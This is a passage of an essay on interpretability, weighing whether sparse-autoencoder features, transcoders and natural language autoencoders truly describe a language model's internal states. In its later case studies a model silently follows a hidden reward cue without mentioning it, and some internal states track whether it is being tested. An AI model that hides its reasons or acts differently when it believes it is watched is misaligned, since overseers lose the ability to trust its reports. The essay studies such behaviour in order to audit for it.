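"The word hereby" is a label of the same kind, so its F1 of 0.96 is not evidence that the model has learned anything about contracts, promises or even English. A label such as "performative statements" would be harder to explain this way, because those statements use many different words.

Heap and colleagues measured this difference with the entropy of each latent's activity over tokens:

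$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

Here p_t is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t in its strongest examples. A latent that fires only on "hereby" has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activity equally among four tokens has an entropy of 2 bits. The entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models and stayed low in random ones. Only the trained models had latents that both fired on many different tokens and had labels that predicted their activity well, so Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models. Their result shows that we can't tell from an average score whether a dictionary contains learned features. The label "the word Stark" is still true of its latent, which does respond to that word.

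### Dictionaries with random parts

A trained network might have features that the SAE fails to find. To test this, researchers need to know the true features in advance. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations of 100 numbers each by adding about 20 features from a set of 3,200 random directions. They then trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents, about 20 of them active at a time, matching the number and sparsity of the true features.

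When every feature was equally common, one type, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three reproduced about 67 per cent of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. In one of them, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent pointing in nearly the same direction. When some features were much rarer than others, as we would expect in language, all four types reproduced 71 per cent of the variation. TopK then recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The remaining latents can't match features we haven't discovered yet, because the list of features in this experiment is complete.

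For real activations there is no such list, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that had random parts. They used a layer of Gemma-2 and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. In one version they fixed the decoder columns at random directions, and in another they fixed the encoder rows. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder column could move, but only as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors with the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.)

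| SAE | Share of variation reproduced | Score for causal editing |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The editing test measures, for example, whether changing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its output that Parisians speak French. On a test of how well labels predict activity, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. For each latent, that test used 50 passages that activated it and 50 that did not, a balance that makes it easier for vague labels to score well.

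Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. That seems right, but the soft-frozen SAE, which comes closest to the trained one, is much less random than it sounds because it still has plenty of room to learn. A column of length one with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 in any direction at right angles to that starting point. It could therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with one of the model's own directions, whereas two random directions in a space of this size typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The versions with fully frozen parts test randomness better, and they did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. They still did well at detecting concepts with a single latent, and at one setting the SAE with a frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained one. With tens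 of thousands of latents, at least one is likely to correlate with almost any concept.

### Would another training run find the same latent?

If a dictionary lists units that the model really has, training it again should produce much the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initialization. They matched the latents of the two dictionaries one to one to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the encoder rows and once using the decoder columns. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

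For a dictionary of 32,768 latents on a small Pythia model, 42 per cent were shared, compared with 30 per cent for a dictionary of 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B. The type of SAE matters, since earlier studies of SAEs with the older ReLU design and smaller dictionaries found that over 90 per cent were shared.

One of the unshared latents closely resembles latent 4,711. Its label describes definite articles and other words common in formal and legal language, such as licensing terms and court documents, and the label scored 0.91 on a detection test. The latent paired with it in the second dictionary had an alignment of only 0.27 and a label about punctuation and short connecting words. Someone who had started from the second set of random numbers would have found no such latent to label, at least in a dictionary of 32,768 latents.

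A realist could reply that the model has more features than one dictionary can hold, so each run finds a different sample. But if every feature were equally easy to find, a latent would have a 42 per cent chance of turning up in each new run, and the share missing from eight further runs would be

$$(1-0.42)^8\approx 0.013$$

When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of latents appeared in only one of them. The reply therefore works only if some features are much harder to find than others. That is possible, because the latents that fired most often tended to appear in all nine SAEs, while those that fired most rarely tended to appear in only one. But we would expect the same pattern if many of the rare latents were by-products of training.

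Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. With 5 million activations, 2 per cent of the latents strictly matched one in the reference, and with 50 million, 29 per cent did. The SAEs trained on less data already reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference. Scores for automated labels didn't rise consistently with more data, and in several settings they were higher with less. A label's score is therefore a poor guide to whether its latent would still appear in an SAE trained on more data.

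Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, given four assumptions, dictionaries trained on different amounts of data will agree in the long run. One assumption is that all the best solutions to the training problem contain the same features, apart from their order. That assumption is close to what a realist believes about SAEs, so the theorem can't be used as evidence for that belief.

Latents that don't recur from run to run may still correspond to something real. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Gerasimov's team found that unstable latents cluster in small regions of activation space that do recur. If so, a label for one of these latents would describe a real region that the SAE has divided in one of many possible ways. Similarly, we can locate any point on a sheet of paper by its distances along two edges or along two diagonals, and neither pair of axes is the correct one. The label would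 be rather like Priestley's "dephlogisticated air", which referred to oxygen even though the theory behind the name was wrong.

Finding the same feature in two SAEs doesn't prove that it is a real part of the model. SAEs with the same design and training data share biases, so both could produce the same spurious feature.

### Splitting and absorption

Some mistakes follow from the SAE's loss, so we should expect them to recur. The simplest is splitting, where several latents in a larger dictionary replace one in a smaller dictionary. A latent for contracts might become separate latents for leases, licences and employment agreements. Splitting can be harmless, since leases and licences are different things.

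Absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, is more troublesome. In absorption, a general latent does not fire on some inputs it should cover, and a more specific latent fires instead. The latent for words starting with S that misses "short" is one example. Paulo and Belrose give another, in which a "starts with L" latent does not fire on "lion" and a "lion" latent fires instead.

The sparsity penalty shows why training would favour this. Suppose the model has a direction u for "starts with L" and a direction v for "lion", both of length one and at right angles. On the word "lion" the activation is u + v. The SAE could rebuild it in two ways:

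$$u+v=1\cdot u+1\cdot v \qquad\text{or}\qquad u+v=\sqrt2\cdot\frac{u+v}{\sqrt2}$$

The first way uses two latents with a value of 1 each, so the sum in the penalty is 2. The second uses a single latent whose decoder column combines both directions, and the sum is about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the second has the lower loss. Since "lion" always starts with L, the SAE never has to reconstruct v alone, and the latent for "starts with L" can stay at zero on "lion".

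The label "starts with L" is true of the model's own direction u, which has no exceptions, but false of the dictionary entry, which excludes "lion". So whether the label is correct depends on which of the two it denotes. Changing it to "starts with L, except lion" would improve its score but make it a worse description of the model.

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like a real case, found with a tool for comparing pairs of latents. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents for the model Gemma-2-9B, latent 13,143 fires on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state". Latent 13,256 fires only on "state". An expert who saw the two side by side judged the boundary between them arbitrary. The label of latent 13,256, "references to 'state'", is correct, so nobody would have noticed the problem from the label alone.

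The expert may be right, but the examples alone aren't enough to tell. "State" is a common word with its own meanings, so the model could well have a unit for it. The answer depends on whether the model also has a unit for the letters "sta" that is active on "state". Researchers could look for one by asking the model which letters "state" begins with and checking which directions affect the answer.

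Arbitrary splits of this kind seem to be rare. The three experts who used the tool ended up with 57, 18 and 42 such latents out of 16,384. However, they inspected only some of the pairs, and a classifier with limited accuracy extended their judgements to the rest. All three classed far more latents, between 43 and 47 per cent, as firing on examples with no coherent pattern.

### Does the model have features of its own?

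The case that labelled features are real parts of the model rests, like the case for electrons, on results that would otherwise be a strange coincidence. When researchers swapped the Texas feature for a California one, the model answered "Sacramento". Two models trained from different starting points each yielded a latent for the same pieces of Arabic script. Trained networks also have latents for ideas that many different words express, while random networks don't.

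But this argument supports only the claim that some of what a model represents corresponds to directions we can find and label. The strong feature hypothesis makes the broader claim that everything a model computes consists of operations on such directions, each with a single meaning that a person could understand. If that were true, a large enough list of labels would completely describe the model. No number of successful examples could establish the hypothesis, and there are several reasons to doubt it.

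A dictionary's list of latents might obscure how a model combines features. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with three directions for colours and three for shapes. A large enough dictionary could instead learn nine latents, one for each combination, and the sparsity penalty would favour this for the same reason that it favours absorption. "Red triangles" would then be a perfect label for one of the nine. It would predict when that latent fires, and turning the latent up would make the model write about red triangles. But the model would have no separate direction for red triangles, only one for red and one for triangles.

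Some of what a model can do may not involve a labelled unit. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit representations, which a system stores, from tacit ones, which are only dispositions to behave in certain ways. A chess program that searches many moves ahead can choose one move over another without storing any reason for the choice. If a language model pursued a goal in this way, a search through its dictionary for the goal would find nothing. Conversely, a model might have a real unit that counts the steps in an internal procedure but looks like noise to anyone who tries to label it from the texts that activate it.

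*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds a statistical reason for caution. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. Testing many latents can produce the same kind of error. If we check 16,384 unrelated latents for a correlation with contracts and accept any result that would occur by chance at most 5 per cent of the time, we should expect about 819 false discoveries.

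Researchers can correct for this. The paper also raises a deeper problem, which is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well. In that case, no correction or amount of data of the same kind will identify the right one. For example, the six-latent and nine-latent dictionaries both rebuild every activation perfectly. The paper proposes that we give up looking for the one true explanation and treat explanations as simplified models, judged by how well they help us answer chosen questions about the network, including questions about interventions. Paulo and Belrose similarly view SAEs as useful ways of dividing up activation space.

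This pragmatic view suits many uses of labels. Someone who wants to find leases can use latent 4,711 whether or not the model has a corresponding unit. But the view suits other uses badly, such as an auditor's search for latents about deception. If she finds none in the dictionary, she can't conclude that the model doesn't represent deception, because that conclusion is about the model's own units and requires a complete list of them. Even when the dictionary has a suitable latent, Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that splitting and absorption can leave it inactive on a text where the information is present.

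The answer to the question of realism may also differ between latents. There is good reason to think a latent corresponds to something in the model if it recurs across runs, fires on many different words and has the predicted effect when researchers change it. Few latents have passed all three tests, and latent 4,711 has so far passed none.

### When the label belongs to a substitute model

An SAE rebuilds the activations of one layer. A transcoder instead imitates a component of the model: it receives the same input x and learns to produce the same output. If M is the component and T the transcoder, the loss becomes

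$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\|M(x)-T(x)\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1\Big]$$

where z again lists the values of the latents. Researchers can put transcoders in place of the original components and trace how one latent affects the next. The result is a substitute model, like the one that supplied the features in the Dallas study.

A substitute's output does depend on its labelled latents, but using a substitute adds a step between the label and the original model. The label describes a latent of the substitute, and the substitute represents the model. Frigg and Nguyen's example of the Phillips–Newlyn machine, a hydraulic model of an economy, shows how the second step can fail. The machine needs a pump to return water to the top, and the label "pump" would describe that part correctly, but it wouldn't follow that the economy has a pump.

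A perfect imitation wouldn't remove the difficulty. Suppose a component takes two numbers, a and b, squares each of them and subtracts the second square from the first. A substitute could add the numbers, subtract them, and multiply the results, since

$$a^2-b^2=(a+b)(a-b)$$

For the inputs 5 and 3, the component and the substitute both reach 16, but the component first computes 25 and 9, while the substitute first computes 8 and 2. The label "sum of the inputs" is true of one of the substitute's units for every input, but the component doesn't compute that sum as an intermediate step.

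Changing a latent in the substitute and watching the substitute's output would therefore only confirm how the substitute works. The Dallas result is stronger because the intervention changed Claude's own answer. Controls with random parts could also show how much of a transcoder's apparent success depends on what it has learned. Korznikov and colleagues say their method would apply to transcoders, but they haven't tried it and don't claim the results would be the same.

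## Can a text identify an internal state and still misdescribe it?

An SAE or a transcoder produces thousands of units for researchers to label, and these may not be the units the model itself uses. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't use such units. It turns a whole activation into a few sentences of English, then tries to reconstruct the activation from those sentences alone. If the reconstruction succeeds, the sentences must contain a lot of information about the activation, but they could still describe it wrongly.

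### From an activation to English and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build an NLA from two copies of the language model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, writes the text, and the other, the reconstructor, reads it:

1. The researchers run the model on some text and record its activation h on one token, usually in a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
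2. They insert h into the verbalizer's prompt, where the vector for a word would normally go. The prompt asks for a description of the vector, and the verbalizer writes four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one h came from, reads this text and nothing else. A learned formula converts its activation on the last token into an estimate of h, written ĥ.
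4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared distance between h and ĥ.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement. The verbalizer writes several texts for the same activation, and training makes the texts that lead to the smallest reconstruction errors more likely.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

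$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|_2^2}$$

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned the average, whatever the text, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Suppose the only activations are (3, 4) and (1, 0). Their average is (2, 2), and the squared distance from each to the average is 5. If the reconstructor returns (3, 3) for the first and (1, 1) for the second, both squared errors are 1, so the FVE is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report values between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

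Unlike a label, an NLA text describes a whole activation rather than one feature. On the word "indemnify" in the lease, latent 4,711 was presumably one of many active latents. A text about the same activation might mention contracts, a formal tone and the noun that should come next, and nobody could tell which part of the activation led to which phrase. The label "legal contracts" is a general claim about latent 4,711, which researchers can check on 10,000 snippets, but an NLA text applies to a single activation and yields no predictions about others. The text does have one advantage over the label, because the activation it describes certainly belongs to the model.

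### Why the text is in English

The developers acknowledge that "nothing in this objective constrains the NLA explanation z to be human-readable". Two additions to the training keep it readable.

The first is a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and summarizes what a language model would probably be thinking about where each snippet stops. The researchers then train the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even though the FVE rose.

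The second addition is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. During joint training, the penalty lowers the verbalizer's reward if its word choices move too far from what they were after the warm start. So the NLA gets its readable style by imitating summaries from a model that was given the snippets but not the activations.

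### A code made of soups

Suppose activations are pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 9, and the verbalizer and reconstructor share a code that uses a different soup for each digit, with minestrone for 3 and gazpacho for 4. For the activation (3, 4), the verbalizer writes "minestrone, then gazpacho", and the reconstructor returns (3, 4). The FVE is exactly 1. But if the model was reading a lease, anyone who reads the text as English will wrongly think it was processing something about soup.

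Real activations contain thousands of numbers and NLA texts have fewer than 500 tokens, so a real code could convey only an approximation. The example still illustrates Šekrst and Geld's argument. The reconstruction error depends on a text only through the vector that the reconstructor computes from it, so a true text and a false text that lead to the same vector get the same score. A good score therefore shows that a text is sufficient to recover the activation, but not that it is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes the role the activation plays.

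Šekrst and Geld give the example of a text with two clauses. The first describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second describes it as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first clause might be enough to locate the activation. If it is, we could delete the second, or replace it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the reconstruction might be just as good. Šekrst and Geld accept that a clause about the state's purpose can affect the reconstruction, but they argue that it then raises the score by moving the estimate closer to h, whether or not the clause is true.

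In Donnellan's example, a guest asks about "the man drinking a martini" and succeeds in asking about a man who is drinking water. A reconstructor can likewise identify the right internal state from a text that misdescribes it. With latent 4,711, the number identifies the latent and a separate phrase describes it, so nobody would think the phrase is accurate just because the number picks out the right latent. An NLA text identifies and describes the state with the same words, which makes it much easier to mistake successful identification for evidence of an accurate description.

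This argument shows that a false text can score as well as a true one, but not that trained NLAs often produce such texts. The reconstructor starts as a language model trained on ordinary prose, so it might recover activations better from true descriptions than from false ones, which would make the score an indirect sign of truth.

### Does a false claim make the reconstruction worse?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting single claims about the input from NLA texts. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But deleting false claims related to the input worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones, so false claims can help too. Both trends were noisy. Šekrst and Geld think the trends arise because a claim helps if its wording leads to the right region of activation space, and true claims usually lead closest to it. They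 add that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while the reconstruction improved. If false claims made the reconstruction much worse, we would expect training to have reduced them.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a published NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B to compare whole texts by how closely the direction of their reconstructions matched that of the real activation. The verbalizer's own text gave a closer match than texts about other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It gave a closer match than copies of itself with one claim changed, for example from "trademark" to "copyright", only 60.2 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent interval, from 47 to 73 per cent, includes chance.

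The geometry explains why one word matters so little. The reconstruction is already about 22 degrees away from the real activation. Changing one token moves it by about 1.6 degrees, nearly at right angles to the existing error, so the new error θ satisfies

$$\cos\theta\approx\cos 22^\circ\cdot\cos 1.6^\circ$$

This increases θ by only about 0.06 degrees. Light paraphrases that kept every claim increased the error by 1.78 degrees on average, so by this measure a faithful rewording did worse than a changed claim.

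However, Denamganaï assumes that the verbalizer's own text is true, and NLA texts often contain false claims. When the original claim was false, both claims being compared were false, and even a perfect judge of truth would be scored correct only about half the time. The 60.2 per cent figure may therefore understate how well the reconstructor distinguishes true claims from false ones.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took texts from an NLA for a model of the same family and changed 1,517 specific claims in them, one at a time. Only about 2 per cent of the changes made the reconstruction clearly worse. This figure is a lower bound, because the test also missed information known to be in the activations. Dingeto then trained small NLAs on artificial stories and market scenes whose content was known exactly. In all five runs with standard training, the pair developed something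 like the soup code, and the reconstructor relied on false wording. A second reconstructor, trained without that pair's texts, made little use of the false wording but still used the true claims.

Larger NLAs show few signs of such a code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the texts, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. This is good evidence that the information is mostly in the meaning or theme of the words rather than in a code, but it isn't evidence that the claims are true, because rewording or translating a false claim preserves its meaning.

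### What the developers' tests support

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not treat reconstruction as proof of accuracy. They recommend reading NLA texts for recurring themes because specific details are often wrong. They also warn that the verbalizer is a full language model and might infer things the activation does not encode. They therefore checked their case studies by other methods.

One check involved a rhyme. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the next line with "rabbit". The NLA text for the line break already mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They reconstructed an activation from each version and added the difference, scaled to a chosen strength α, to the model's activation at the line break:

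$$h'=h+\alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|},\qquad \Delta=\hat h_{\text{mouse}}-\hat h_{\text{rabbit}}$$

The edit worked about half the time, producing lines ending in "mouse" or "house", though some of the completions were odd. When the researchers instead replaced the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited text, Opus 4.6 kept its original rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on the older Claude Haiku 3.5, in the layer where earlier research had located its planning.

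The result supports the claims that the state at the line break influences the rhyme and that "rabbit" identifies something relevant in that state. It is not evidence for the rest of the text, which described a collection of "foolish poetry" and quoted lines that were not in the prompt. Both versions of the text contained these invented details, so their effects would largely cancel when one version was subtracted from the other. The edit might also just make the word "mouse" more likely, as the developers acknowledge.

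Their next experiment addresses this. The system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA texts and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random vector. Making the word "penalty" more likely could not explain this shift. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice, but say it might be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs. They are right that the word "belief" goes beyond the evidence, but the model's behaviour did change in the direction that the English meaning of the edit predicts. A reconstruction score alone could not have shown this. However, the setting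 is fragile, and the developers could not reproduce the original behaviour through Claude's public interface.

Four other case studies support different parts of what NLA texts claim:

| Case | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| NLA texts mentioned Russian well before Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The researchers then found training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. | NLA texts can suggest a correct hypothesis about the cause of a behaviour. | Whether the other claims in the same texts are true |
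| A rigged tool returned 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491. NLA texts suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand, and a separate analysis of its features agreed. | The model had computed an answer in advance and drew on it. | Whether the texts' references to deception describe anything in the model |
| NLA texts mentioned testing more often when researchers steered the model towards awareness of a test, and less often when they made test prompts more realistic. | Some state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. | Whether the state is a belief about tests or, for instance, a response to artificial prompts |
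| Auditing agents with an NLA found out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved oddly, without access to its training data. | NLA texts can reveal something the model has learned. | Whether the information came from the activation or from the verbalizer, which began as a copy of the same model |

Šekrst and Geld object that there is usually no independent record of the truth about hidden aims and deception, where people most want to use NLAs. But they propose that researchers could still edit a claim about what a state does and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score doesn't support that claim. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether the result is what they would expect if the claim were true.

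### Tests by other researchers

Some later evidence favours NLAs. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied an NLA to the difference between the activations of models trained to conceal a secret word and those of the original model. They recovered the word for most of the trained models. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book. With almost every wording of the question, it did better from NLA texts than from the writing itself. A private code could not explain this, because the model that answered the questions was not the reconstructor.

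Bazzani and Mossing also found that better reconstruction does not always make the texts more useful, although Anthropic had said that explanations become more informative as reconstruction improves. In their experiments, every score rose over the first 100 training steps. After that, the texts became worse at revealing a book's period and the method behind a mathematical answer, even as reconstruction kept improving.

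They then added a short final phase of training in which a judge model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, and the texts' claims about the input became more accurate. Penalising false claims throughout training had mostly made the texts vaguer, which is an easy way to avoid being wrong. The judge could check claims about the input and what might come next, but not claims about why the model did something. On that harder question, Bazzani and Mossing cite a study by Karvonen's team, in which NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

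### A connection that nobody stipulated

Warren and Revere agreed on what their lanterns would stand for, but nobody decided which words would go with which activation. Training adjusted two networks until the second could recover an activation from the text the first produced for it. The developers did decide to treat the texts as explanations, and Callender and Cohen could say that this stipulation makes each text represent its activation. But the second network could recover the activation from the text even if nobody had made that decision, so stipulation is not the only way to tie words to an internal state.

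Training produces a way to recover the activation from the words, but this mapping need not match what the words mean in English. Under the soup code, "minestrone, then gazpacho" means (3, 4), which is true of the activation. Read as English, it is a false description of a model that was processing a lease. The warm start and the KL penalty keep the verbalizer's words close to ordinary usage, but neither checks its sentences against the activation. An auditor who reads that a model suspects a test will understand those words as English, so she needs evidence that the English sentence is true. The reconstructor's success with the same words doesn't provide that evidence.
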